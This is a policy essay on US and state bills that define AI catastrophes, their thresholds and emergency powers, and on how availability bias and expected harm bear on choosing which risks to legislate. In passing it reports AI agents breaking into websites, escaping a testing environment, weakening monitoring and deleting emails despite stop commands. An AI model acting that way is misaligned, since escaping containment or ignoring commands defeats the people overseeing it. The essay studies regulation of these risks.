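Reason's main objection is that companies would spend time and money "bubble-wrapping" their products instead of keeping America ahead in AI. However, the bill would not require any change to a product, and its threshold was meant to exempt all but the largest systems. A foreign company that deployed such a system in American commerce would have the same duties, although it would be difficult to collect a fine from one that had only posted its model online.

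A more substantial drawback is the risk of theft. The secretary could ask for the weights of every leading American model, and any foreign intelligence service would want that collection. The Energy Department has long experience with nuclear secrets, but the bill has no section on protecting what companies hand over. The sponsors could fix this by adding a paragraph.

Chemical Facility Security News conceded that the bill gives the department no regulatory power, but called it "a de facto regulatory scheme" because of the fines and expected it to grow into real regulation. That prediction is reasonable because the bill commissions a licensing plan. Whether it is a reason to oppose the bill depends on what the tests find, and Congress would have to vote again in any case.

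Supporters should worry more about the limits of testing before release. Daniel Ho, of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, and two colleagues argue in a paper cited by Biometric Update that such testing cannot identify all of AI's risks. Ho wants the government to collect reports of failures after release too. S. 2938 defines an adverse AI incident at length but doesn't require anyone to report one, so OpenAI could have kept its October incidents to itself without breaking this law.

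### Where the bill stands

The Senate referred S. 2938 to its Commerce Committee on the day the bill was introduced. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who chairs one of the committee's subcommittees, became a cosponsor in March 2026. According to Chemical Facility Security News' *New Cosponsor Added for S 2938* (2026), her support might be enough to get the bill considered, though the AI industry's opposition might still stop it. *S. 2938*, a summary on the legislation-tracking site Legisletter, showed no further action as of June.

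In September, after a summer of incidents, Hawley and Blumenthal tried again to pass the bill by asking congressional leaders for a vote, according to Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*. In their letter, they cited swarms of rogue AI agents that had broken into public websites and systems, and argued that "industry-led evaluations are not enough." They had no such events to cite when they wrote the bill in 2025, and neither did the sponsors of the launch ban when they wrote theirs. House Speaker Mike Johnson signaled that the House would not act on AI before the November elections, and President Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world a hoax.

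Other proposals had also overtaken theirs. That same month, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that people following the talks saw a different Senate bill, from Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune, as the only one with a chance before 2027. At a hearing on September 30, Hawley promoted a coming bill to make technology companies liable for attacks by their AI agents, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). By December, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counted three serious bills on advanced AI, not including S. 2938. All three would let the government block a dangerous model, a power that reporters had mistakenly attributed to Hawley and Blumenthal's bill.

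S. 2938 will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress acts first, which is very unlikely. Democrats take control of Congress that month, so Blumenthal could reintroduce the bill from the majority and rewrite its definitions.

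## Bills that name several catastrophes or leave the danger to a regulator

Congress put a list of catastrophes into law almost three years before Hawley and Blumenthal introduced S. 2938. Senators Rob Portman, an Ohio Republican, and Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, wrote the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which passed in December 2022 as part of the fiscal 2023 NDAA. It listed severe pandemics, nuclear war, asteroid and comet impacts, supervolcanoes, sudden changes in climate, and threats from emerging technologies. Later bills based duties for AI companies on shorter lists, and the newest would let officials act against unlisted dangers.

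The 2022 act orders the homeland security secretary and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency to assess events that could seriously set back human civilization. The assessment must include expert estimates of the events' likelihood and consequences over the next 30 years. Few other scenario bills require an estimate of how likely the disaster is. The two officials must also add a strategy for protecting civilians to federal emergency plans, but the act does not regulate anyone.

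The think tank RAND carried out the assessment for the two agencies and published it in October 2024, although the act had set a one-year deadline. RAND treated AI as a danger in its own right and as something that amplifies others, including nuclear war and pandemics. Listing all these hazards together makes them look more comparable than they are. Scientists can use craters and ash deposits to estimate how often asteroids strike and volcanoes erupt. There is no such record for AI catastrophes, so any estimate of their likelihood depends almost entirely on expert judgment.

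### The Romney framework and bill

In April 2024, Senators Mitt Romney of Utah, Jack Reed of Rhode Island, Jerry Moran of Kansas and Angus King of Maine published a framework for what they called extreme AI risks. They limited it to the misuse of AI for biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear attacks and left bias, fraud and disinformation to others. They had not decided who should oversee AI companies, and suggested a new coordinating body, an existing department or a new agency as options.

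By December they had chosen the Commerce Department. The *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, which Maggie Hassan of New Hampshire also sponsored, would have created an office there to review the largest models before deployment. The bill would have required the office to design an evaluation for developers to use. Like S. 2938, it set its threshold at 10^26 training operations, but it covered only models that were general-purpose or designed for work in biology, chemistry, radioactive materials, nuclear development or cyber operations.

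The bill added radiological risks to the framework's four and allowed no others. The office's standards for red-teaming could "only address" chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks. They would not have covered a model's attempts to avoid shutdown unless those attempts bore on one of the five risks. The commerce secretary could recommend changes to the definition of a covered model every two years, but those changes also had to be based on the five risks, and Congress would have had to enact them.

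To cover dangers the sponsors had not imagined, the office would have studied "unforeseen challenges and new risks" every two years and reported to Congress. This was a sensible addition to a closed list, but the first study was not due until three years after enactment, or December 2027 at the latest. AI agents were already breaking into other companies' systems by mid-2026.

Romney introduced the bill on December 19, 2024, about two weeks before that Congress ended and he left the Senate, which was too late for it to pass. It served mainly as a model for other bills. Reed later helped write the Senate committee's ban on AI making nuclear launch decisions.

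### How California and New York define a catastrophe

States passed the first laws that apply such definitions to AI companies. California had nearly enacted one in 2024, SB 1047. According to the *SB 53 APCP Analysis* (2025), a legislative committee's account of the bill's successor, SB 1047 would have prohibited anyone from releasing or using a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. The bill covered weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, crimes by unsupervised models and other grave harms "of comparable severity". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it but agreed that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting.

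Newsom signed the successor, SB 53, on September 29, 2025, the day Hawley and Blumenthal introduced S. 2938. SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but it omits the prohibition and the open-ended last item. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes the law as starting with transparency to build the evidence that later regulation would need.

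SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model, one of the most powerful general-purpose AI models, will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of these things:

- giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
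- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user

The law excludes information that is publicly available in similar form from a source other than an AI model of this kind, lawful activity by the federal government, and harm to which the model did not materially contribute. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions of covered models and developers, but only the legislature can add a cause to the list.

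New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, and a ban on large developers deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of such harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December on the condition that the legislature amend it. The amended act dropped the ban and adopted California's definition almost word for word, including its lower threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries. Illinois has since enacted a frontier AI law. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, finds that all three states rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

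The 2026 federal FRONTIER Act uses the same definition with a few changes, so California's drafting now matters well beyond the state. The table applies these definitions to six events, each of which kills more than 50 people in total.

| Event | Romney bill's five risks | SB 53 and amended RAISE Act | FRONTIER Act, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A novice spreads a virus made with a chatbot's help | Covered | Covered if the help was expert-level | Covered if the help was not publicly available |
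| A person uses a model's help to attack hospital computers | Covered | Not covered if a person directs the attack | Covered if the help went into a cyber weapon |
| An agent evades its operator's control and makes two trains collide | Only if this counts as a cyber risk | Covered | Covered |
| Dispatchers follow a model's mistaken advice and two trains collide | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
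| A model gives lethal medical advice in many separate conversations | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| A president orders a nuclear strike after AI software reports a false attack | Doubtful | Not covered | Not covered |

California's gap on cyberattacks is probably unintentional. The item on weapons covers help given to a person but does not mention cyber weapons, while the item on cyberattacks covers only a model acting without oversight. Neither covers a criminal who directs a model to carry out a cyberattack. The FRONTIER Act closes this gap by adding cyber weapons to the first item.

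The state definitions and the one in the FRONTIER Act would leave the nuclear scenario that Markey and Lieu wrote about entirely to other laws, because a president's order involves a human decision, no one has built a weapon with the model's help, and the launch would presumably count as lawful federal activity.

### Fifty deaths as a legal test

A company cannot comply with a law that only describes an engineered virus or a rogue agent, because the company would not know which risks are serious enough to act on. The threshold sets a minimum size, which excludes most of the trivial faults that S. 2938 would count as loss of control and gives officials in different states the same measure.

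SB 53's casualty threshold is easy to apply after a disaster, when the casualties can be counted. To apply it beforehand, a regulator has to show that more than 50 casualties are foreseeable, that the risk is material, that the model would contribute materially, and that all the harm would come from a single incident. The bill does not specify how probable a harm must be to count as material, so one official might ignore a one-in-10,000 chance that another might consider intolerable.

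The requirement that deaths come from a single incident can matter more than the number of deaths required. Suppose one model has a one-in-10,000 chance of helping to cause an epidemic that kills 5 million people, which is 500 deaths on average. Another model is certain to cause 1,000 deaths, each in a separate accident. The first model meets the definition if a one-in-10,000 risk is material, but the second never does, although it would cause twice as many deaths on average. There is a reasonable case for treating the epidemic as worse, since a society can recover from scattered accidents and existing product law already covers many of them, but the definition includes no reason for doing so.

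AI testers have few records of past failures to calculate from, so they replace the number with something they can measure. SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they set thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. For example, a developer might decide that a model reaches a threshold when it helps novices complete a certain laboratory task. The biology trials showed that even that kind of help is hard to measure, and no formula converts the result into a number of deaths.

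The figure of 50 therefore mostly defines what companies must write about, and developers test their models against their own thresholds. That is acceptable in a disclosure law, where an overly cautious reading means some extra paperwork for a company. It is a much harder problem when a government wants to use the same words to take a model off the market, as the FRONTIER Act would.

### The FRONTIER Act

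The FRONTIER Act began as part of the Great American AI Act, a much larger discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released in June 2026. The draft also covered the workforce, AI literacy, cybersecurity and international standards, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The Foundation for American Innovation reports that the draft ran to nearly 300 pages and drew substantial criticism because it would override state laws.

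Obernolte introduced a much narrower bill on July 23. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* identifies it as H.R. 9925 and reports five original cosponsors, including Trahan. In the sponsors' announcement, published by the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, Representative Erin Houchin of Indiana cited an advanced AI system that had broken out of its developer's testing environment that same week.

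The *FRONTIER Act* (2026) keeps California's threshold of 50 people or $1 billion and its three kinds of cause. It adds cyber weapons and replaces "expert-level" help with "assistance that is not publicly available". Under the new wording, a developer could argue that its model's advice is publicly available if a rival's chatbot gives the same advice to anyone who asks. The exclusion for public information counts only sources other than AI models of this kind, which suggests that the drafters did not intend this result, but they should have used the same phrase in both places.

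The bill also excludes a fall in share prices from what counts as property damage. If a model set off a stock market crash, investors' losses on their shares would therefore not count toward the $1 billion threshold.

Only Congress could add a cause to the list. The Commerce Department's new under secretary for AI security could change which companies the law covers, but only by raising the thresholds for computation, revenue and spending. The bill requires the under secretary to consider improvements in algorithmic efficiency when setting the thresholds. Such improvements are a reason to lower the computation threshold, which the under secretary could not do.

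The duties increase with the size of the company:

| Developer | Threshold | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report with each new model; report critical safety incidents |
| Large | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an outside auditor every year; report on risks from internal use, normally every three months |
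| Very large | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years | Retain a licensed verification organization, which reports at least every six months |

The under secretary could also order an extra assessment of a very large developer after a critical safety incident or a major change to its model. A verification organization that found its earlier approval no longer valid would have seven days to report it.

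The bill counts "loss of control" of a model as a critical safety incident but doesn't define the term, while S. 2938 has the opposite problem. A model's deceiving its developer to get around monitoring also counts if it shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Developers would have 72 hours to report an incident once they had good reason to believe it had occurred, and the bill covers internal use. OpenAI would probably have had to report its October incidents under this law, although its lawyers might have disputed whether agents that weaken monitoring are out of control.

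Verification organizations would judge whether a very large developer had reached "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines these as enough mitigation for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. US transport officials value the prevention of one death at more than $13 million. At that rate, an incident that killed 60 people would cost about $800 million, and a popular model could easily bring greater benefits than that. Read literally, the test would let such a model pass even if the incident were certain, though an evaluator would probably refuse to apply it that way.

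The secretary of commerce could use the emergency power without this comparison. After finding that a model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", the secretary could suspend or restrict its development, deployment or internal use. The secretary must give written reasons, and a technical assessment if the department has published methods that apply. The order takes effect when the developer receives it and normally covers modified versions of the model. The power covers internal use, which S. 2938's ban on deployment would miss.

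The word "imminent" restrains the secretary less than it seems to. The bill defines the phrase as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk is only a foreseeable and material chance of disaster. A risk can therefore qualify even if the disaster is not near. For example, a model that might help someone build a virus in five years arguably presents that risk today. A judge might apply the ordinary meaning of "imminent", but a better draft would require the harm itself to be close.

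*Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, still describes the bill as mainly a visibility bill, though one with strong enforcement. It notes that the bill would override state law in three specific functions, a narrower scope than in the June draft.

Trahan's revised version would leave stronger state laws in place. According to Hashim and colleagues, it keeps the private verification organizations and the power to block dangerous models but sets no binding federal safety standards. Obernolte, the Republican who introduced the original, is not formally a sponsor of the revision, though Trahan says they are still talking.

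### The MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act

Two other proposals from late 2026 give federal officials more discretion. Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to Targeted News Service. In September, he had described researchers losing control of rogue AI agents as "science fiction come to life" and supported putting independent monitors inside AI companies, in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026).

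MONITOR would set up a licensing system that requires developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues point out that this would in effect put the Trump administration's current practice into law. Private verification organizations would do the testing, as under FRONTIER. Under FRONTIER's emergency power, a model can stay on the market until the secretary makes a finding against it, whereas MONITOR would keep it off the market until the government approves it. A licensing official who is unsure about a danger can wait, which favors caution but also delay.

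According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, OpenAI publicly supported licensing for powerful models in 2023, before Washington turned against regulation. S. 2938 would only have commissioned a plan for licensing, while MONITOR would establish licensing directly.

The SAFE AI Act comes from Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican. The three published an outline on November 19 and had a discussion draft by early December. The bill would give a regulator continuing authority over the most advanced AI. Beyer was also one of the four sponsors of the 2023 launch ban, which described a single forbidden act.

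Their draft gives the central role to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office in the Commerce Department. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before they are released or used internally. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the commerce secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would also be liable if their models took unintended actions that harmed third parties. Because this liability does not depend on a list of catastrophes, it could cover harms far smaller than 50 deaths.

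SAFE also addresses AI that speeds up the development of more powerful AI, a danger that the FRONTIER Act's list does not mention. CAISI could require companies to stay within "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and to maintain a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues read this as enough to ban fully automated AI research. The power is very broad because CAISI could limit progress before any test had shown that a particular model was dangerous. The argument for it is that a lab whose systems improve themselves might pass through a dangerous stage between evaluations.

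Rep. Sara Jacobs said in her office's announcement of the outline, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), that the bill was "built to adapt as the technology changes" and that its emergency authority targeted models that pose a serious and immediate danger. The secretary would have that authority almost at once, but most other provisions would not take effect for 18 months. Even if Congress passed the bill in January 2027, CAISI could not apply those provisions until mid-2028.

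| Proposal | Who tests | What the government may block | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Outside auditors and licensed private organizations | Development, release or internal use that presents an imminent catastrophic risk | Introduced; not law |
| FRONTIER Act, Trahan's revision | Licensed private organizations | Dangerous models | Put forward without a Republican sponsor |
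| MONITOR Act | Licensed private organizations | Release of any advanced model without approval | Announced December 3 |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside companies | Unacceptably dangerous releases; growth in capabilities beyond set limits | Discussion draft, with one Republican sponsor |

None of these bills can realistically pass before the current Congress ends in early January. Saxena (2026) reported in September, in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, that House committees had approved 11 AI bills over the summer and that none had reached the floor.

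### A closed list or a broad power

The debate over how much discretion to give the government intensified in October, when Politico obtained a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evaded its developer's controls. The reported list omits chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, all of which California's law names.

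Safety advocates were furious about the draft. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argued that the bill was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. A bill that grants a power can also limit it, because when Congress lists the grounds on which an official may act, courts often infer that it meant to exclude all others. If the government now relies on informal pressure or older laws, companies could argue that the new statute has replaced them. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported that Anthropic said it would revise the draft.

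Other critics objected to the casualty threshold, accusing the company of dictating acceptable body counts, according to Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026). The accusation is unfair to thresholds in general, since a law that takes effect at 51 casualties does not make causing 50 lawful, and ordinary liability still applies. It is stronger against this draft, because the bill would also override some state AI laws that apply below the threshold.

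A closed list still has advantages. A developer knows what to test for, an auditor knows what to check, and a judge can tell whether an official has gone beyond the law. Obernolte told Ripon Advance that the FRONTIER Act would give developers "clear rules of the road", and Maloy wanted the same from SAFE. Overreach is a real concern after the Pentagon's action against Anthropic earlier in 2026. An administration with a general power to stop any model it considered dangerous could use that power against a company it disliked, and the company would have trouble proving the motive.

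Under the July FRONTIER text, the commerce secretary, a political appointee, would hold the emergency power alone. The secretary must consult the under secretary before making a finding but does not need the under secretary's agreement, and the secretary appoints the under secretary.

Advocates of broad powers answer that lists go out of date and take too long to add to. For example, Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, reported that a month after Obernolte introduced the bill, Representative Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia wanted to add rules on containing models because of OpenAI's intrusion into Hugging Face. Amending a bill in committee is easy, but once it is law, each addition must pass both chambers and get the president's signature.

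Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argues that the government should begin by checking the companies itself, because a market of independent private evaluators does not yet exist, and should keep the authority to act even after one develops. In September, Senate negotiators considered an even more general approach, a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies (Stan 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Such a duty usually requires reasonable steps to prevent harm, whatever its cause. Judges and regulators would work out its content case by case, which lets it cover new dangers but leaves companies unsure what it requires until somebody sues.

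The two approaches suit different parts of the same law. Routine testing needs a list, because nobody can run an evaluation for an unnamed danger, and a regulator could add to that list by rulemaking without waiting for Congress. An emergency order needs thresholds for severity and evidence more than a list of causes. If officials had good evidence that a model was about to contribute to hundreds of deaths, they should not have to wait because the cause was a train collision rather than a cyberattack.

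Congress could change the FRONTIER Act to work this way by removing the causes from the definition that governs emergency orders and keeping the threshold of 50 people or $1 billion. To guard against abuse, it could require the secretary to show that the harm itself is near and make an order expire within weeks unless a court extends it. Officials would still have to prove a danger that has never happened. Courts would have to demand enough proof to protect the company, rather than simply accept the secretary's word, but not so much that the power became useless.

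## Whether scenario bills address likely risks or memorable ones

Members of Congress choosing which AI disasters to write laws about have much less evidence to go on than a judge reviewing an emergency order against a particular model, because most of those disasters have never happened. Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied how people judge how likely such events are. People tend to go by how easily they can picture the event, and a film or a well-told story can make almost anything easy to picture.

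### Why a detailed story seems probable

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman named this habit the availability heuristic in 1973. In one experiment, they asked 152 people whether each of five consonants, including K, appears more often as the first or third letter of English words. All five are more common in third place, but 105 people chose first place for most of them, because words are easier to recall by their first letter. The habit usually works because common things come to mind easily, but it fails when something other than frequency makes an event memorable. For example, *WarGames* makes it easy to picture a computer launching missiles, but no famous film shows a warning program that overstates its confidence.

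Tversky and Kahneman's 1983 study of the conjunction rule bears even more directly on scenario bills. The rule is a law of probability:

P(A and B) ≤ P(A)

Two events cannot be more likely to happen together than either one is to happen, because every case of both is also a case of each. People often break this rule when the extra event improves the story. In 1982, the two psychologists questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. Some estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Others estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would be suspended. The average estimate was 0.14 percent for the suspension and 0.47 percent for both events. The invasion gave the analysts a reason for the suspension, so the combination seemed more than three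 times as likely as the suspension itself.

For a machine to launch nuclear weapons, a government must give it the power to launch, it must then make a mistake, and people must fail to stop it in time. If each step had a 10 percent chance once the previous one had happened, the chance of all three would be 1 in 1,000. A film shows the steps in order and makes each seem to follow naturally, so viewers are unlikely to multiply the probabilities.

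Each condition a drafter copies from a scenario into a bill can only reduce the number of disasters the bill covers. The 2023 Act, for example, applies only to a launch that involves an autonomous weapon system, lacks meaningful human control and uses federal money. The details that make a danger seem more likely can therefore also narrow the law against it.

Critics of the 1983 study, notably the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer, argued that the wording of the questions caused many of these errors. Tversky and Kahneman themselves found that far fewer people broke the rule when asked how many of 100 people fitted a description than when asked what percentage did. Members of Congress could apply this finding at hearings by asking witnesses to count cases and to estimate each step separately.

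People may disregard an event's low probability even when they know it. Cass Sunstein, a law professor, called this probability neglect in 2002, arguing that people feeling strong emotion focus on how bad an outcome would be and hardly consider its likelihood. One of his examples was an experiment by Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee, in which participants would typically pay $7 to avoid a 1 percent chance of a painful electric shock and only $10 to avoid a 99 percent chance. To avoid the same chances of losing $20, they would pay $1 and $18. The 2023 Act's findings describe the effects of nuclear war but give no odds, which invites the same neglect.

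Sunstein and the economist Timur Kuran had explained in 1999 how such fears spread through what they called an availability cascade. People who know little about a danger adopt others' beliefs, and people with doubts keep quiet so as not to seem callous. Each repetition makes the danger easier to recall. Activists, officials and companies with something to gain can start the process deliberately. Their main example was Love Canal, a neighborhood in New York State built around an old chemical dump, where public alarm helped produce the 1980 Superfund law on toxic waste sites. They argued that the evidence of harm to residents was much weaker than the alarm suggested.

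In April 2023, several outlets repeated the 36 percent statistic without much attention to what the survey had asked, which looks like a small cascade. But the theory predicts that public pressure will push legislators into passing costly laws, and Congress never moved the launch ban out of committee.

### What films and warnings do to public opinion

The political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter tested whether science fiction shapes opinion about autonomous weapons, and described the results on the politics site Good Authority. They surveyed a representative sample of 1,000 Americans and called the weapons "killer robots" for some of them. They asked half the sample about the weapons first and then about which science-fiction films and shows they had seen, and reversed the order for the other half. Neither the label nor the reminder of the films changed opinion overall.

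People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more likely to oppose the weapons, and the reminder strengthened their opposition. The researchers could not randomly assign people to grow up watching such films, so fans may differ from other people in ways unrelated to the films. Few respondents mentioned science fiction when explaining their views in their own words. They gave moral and tactical reasons instead, and the researchers concluded that fear of the weapons themselves drives most of the opposition.

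That is good evidence against the claim that the public supports a ban only because of Hollywood, but weaker evidence about Congress, where a single member who finds a story compelling can write a bill. Buck cited the films, but he also gave a reason unrelated to them.

Some also worry that talk of extinction distracts people from harms that AI already causes. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* by showing people news headlines about catastrophic risks, present harms or the benefits of AI. The study had 10,800 participants, according to a post by Hoes quoted in *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* on the forum LessWrong. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about bias, misinformation and job losses. Participants were more concerned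 about these present harms than about catastrophe, whichever headlines they read.

A citizen can worry about two risks at once, but a committee has a limited number of hearing days, and an NDAA conference settles hundreds of provisions in a few weeks. The experiments therefore cannot rule out that a bill about a memorable disaster takes time from a bill about a likelier one.

### Comparing risks by expected harm

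The usual way to compare measures against different dangers is to estimate each one's yearly benefit:

benefit = probability × harm × share prevented

The probability is the yearly chance of the disaster without the law. The harm is how much damage the disaster would do. The share prevented is the fraction of such disasters that the law would stop.

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose an autonomous nuclear launch has a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000,000, a launch by a president whom AI has misled has a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000, and either would kill 100 million people. The expected deaths are then 100 a year from the autonomous launch and 10,000 a year from the misled president's launch. These are long-run averages, and in almost every year nobody would die.

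| Measure | Yearly chance of the disaster | Share prevented | Expected deaths avoided a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on autonomous launch | 1 in 1,000,000 | 90% | 90 |
| Rules on AI warning and advice | 1 in 10,000 | 10% | 1,000 |

The ban stops nearly every disaster of the kind it covers, but this prevents only 90 of the 10,100 expected deaths, about 0.9 percent. Mediocre rules on warning and advice would prevent eleven times as many. If these numbers were roughly right, a Congress with time for only one measure should choose the rules.

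The ban may still be worth passing, because its benefit has to exceed only its own cost. At the $13 million per life that US transport officials use, avoiding 90 deaths a year is worth about $1.2 billion, while the ban would cost very little. If it cost $10 million a year in legal reviews, its benefit would exceed its cost as long as the yearly chance of an autonomous launch was above about 1 in 117 million.

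The ban's side effects matter more than its financial cost. Lowther and McGiffin wanted a dead hand because they thought it would deter an attack. If they were right, and banning one raised the yearly chance of an equally deadly attack by more than 9 in 10 million, the ban would cause more deaths than it prevented. Such an increase is unlikely because submarines would survive an attack and could still retaliate, but the threshold is low.

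The ban could also make a better law less likely to pass. Suppose a broader law would prevent half of all misled launches and so avoid 5,000 expected deaths a year. If members felt the ban had dealt with the problem, and this cut the broader law's chance of passing by 1.8 percentage points, the loss would cancel the ban's benefit. An equal rise would double the ban's benefit. The case for the ban therefore depends heavily on whether it makes Congress more or less likely to pass the broader law.

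These results depend on the inputs. If misled launches were no more likely than autonomous ones, the ban would remove 45 percent of the total risk. If they were 10,000 times more likely, it would remove less than 0.01 percent. The inputs may also change over time. An autonomous launch is very unlikely while no American government wants a system that can launch on its own, but a permanent statute would also bind a later government that did.

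### What laws mention and what experts fear

The true probabilities of different AI risks are unknown, but researchers have measured how much attention the risks get. In *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*, Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) analyzed 684 federal documents from the AGORA database, including proposed and enacted laws, executive orders and agency papers, dated from January 2020 to January 20, 2026. They used a language model to classify whether each document addressed any of 24 risks from the MIT AI Risk Repository, which condenses about 1,700 risks from 74 earlier lists.

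The documents mention weak security and fraud more often than catastrophic risks. Weak security in AI systems is the most common, appearing in 332 documents. Fraud and scams appear in 160, the category covering cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm in 112, and AI that pursues its own goals in 38. The paper's appendix swaps the definitions of the fraud and weapons categories, so the gap between those two calls for some caution. Documents that mention weapons and mass harm also tend to treat the subject seriously, with 43 percent describing specific measures in detail, one of the highest shares for any risk.

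A count of documents is only a rough measure of attention, since it gives a narrow provision the same weight as a major executive order. AGORA also leaves out general laws that apply to AI without mentioning it. Fraud is already illegal, for example, with or without a cloned voice, so Congress may need fewer new documents about it. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map*, which uses the same method, warns that the language model misunderstood "governance failure", one of the most frequent categories. The period studied also ends before most of the bills and incidents of 2026.

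Hung and colleagues compared attention with danger using an expert survey, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026). In late 2025, 272 specialists answered in three rounds. After each round, they saw one another's anonymous answers and reasons and could revise their own. They estimated the chance that each risk would cause a catastrophe, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, within five years if governments and companies took no new measures. The table sets some of their estimates beside the document counts.

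| Risk | Documents mentioning it, of 684 | Experts' average chance of catastrophe by 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 123 | 21.5% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 112 | 21.0% |
| Concentration of power | 21 | 18.0% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 38 | About 17% |
| Competition that rushes unsafe systems out | 251 | 16.6% |
| False or misleading information | 91 | 12.8% |

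The dangers in the Romney bill, SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act fall largely within the two categories that experts rated most likely to cause a catastrophe, which is the best argument that scenario bills address likely dangers. The experts also thought that sensible precautions would cut the chance in both from about 21 percent to 12 percent, which suggests that legislation could help. Concentration of power, which experts rated close behind, looks much more neglected. It appears in only 21 documents, and none of the federal scenario bills defines a catastrophe that way. Such a definition would be hard to write because power usually shifts gradually, with no single event to forbid.

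The survey provides no direct evidence about the nuclear ban because the experts did not rate a nuclear launch separately. Its weapons category covers everything from computer viruses to engineered diseases and autonomous weapons.

The percentages also deserve much less trust than the ranking. Saeri and colleagues concede that the panel consisted of AI risk specialists, that volunteers for such surveys may be unusually worried, and that specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than people with a record of accurate forecasting do. A $100 billion loss would also count as a catastrophe, even if nobody died. The ranking cannot fully separate likely risks from memorable ones either, because the experts know the same stories as everyone else. When all 272 chose their three top concerns from the full list, excessive reliance on AI came eighth, although those who knew that subject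 best ranked it twentieth for severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that experts may have chosen some risks outside their own fields because those risks were prominent.

### What the incident records can show

Reports of actual harm differ greatly from the scenarios in these bills. The AI Incident Database, a public collection based largely on news stories, added 148 incidents between May and July 2026. Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* (2026) put 27 of them under scams and impersonation, 25 under political influence, 19 under errors in legal filings and other formal records, and 18 under robots, vehicles and other physical systems. Another 11 involved AI agents or AI-assisted hacking.

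A few of the entries resemble the dangers in scenario bills. In one, an AI agent reportedly tried to delete the emails of a Meta executive who works on AI alignment, despite commands to stop. That is a loss of control in the ordinary sense, though a very small one. In another, reports linked a supposedly AI-enabled targeting system to a deadly US strike on an Iranian primary school in February 2026. If the allegation is true, the strike involved software that advises people on targets, which the 2023 launch ban would allow even for nuclear weapons.

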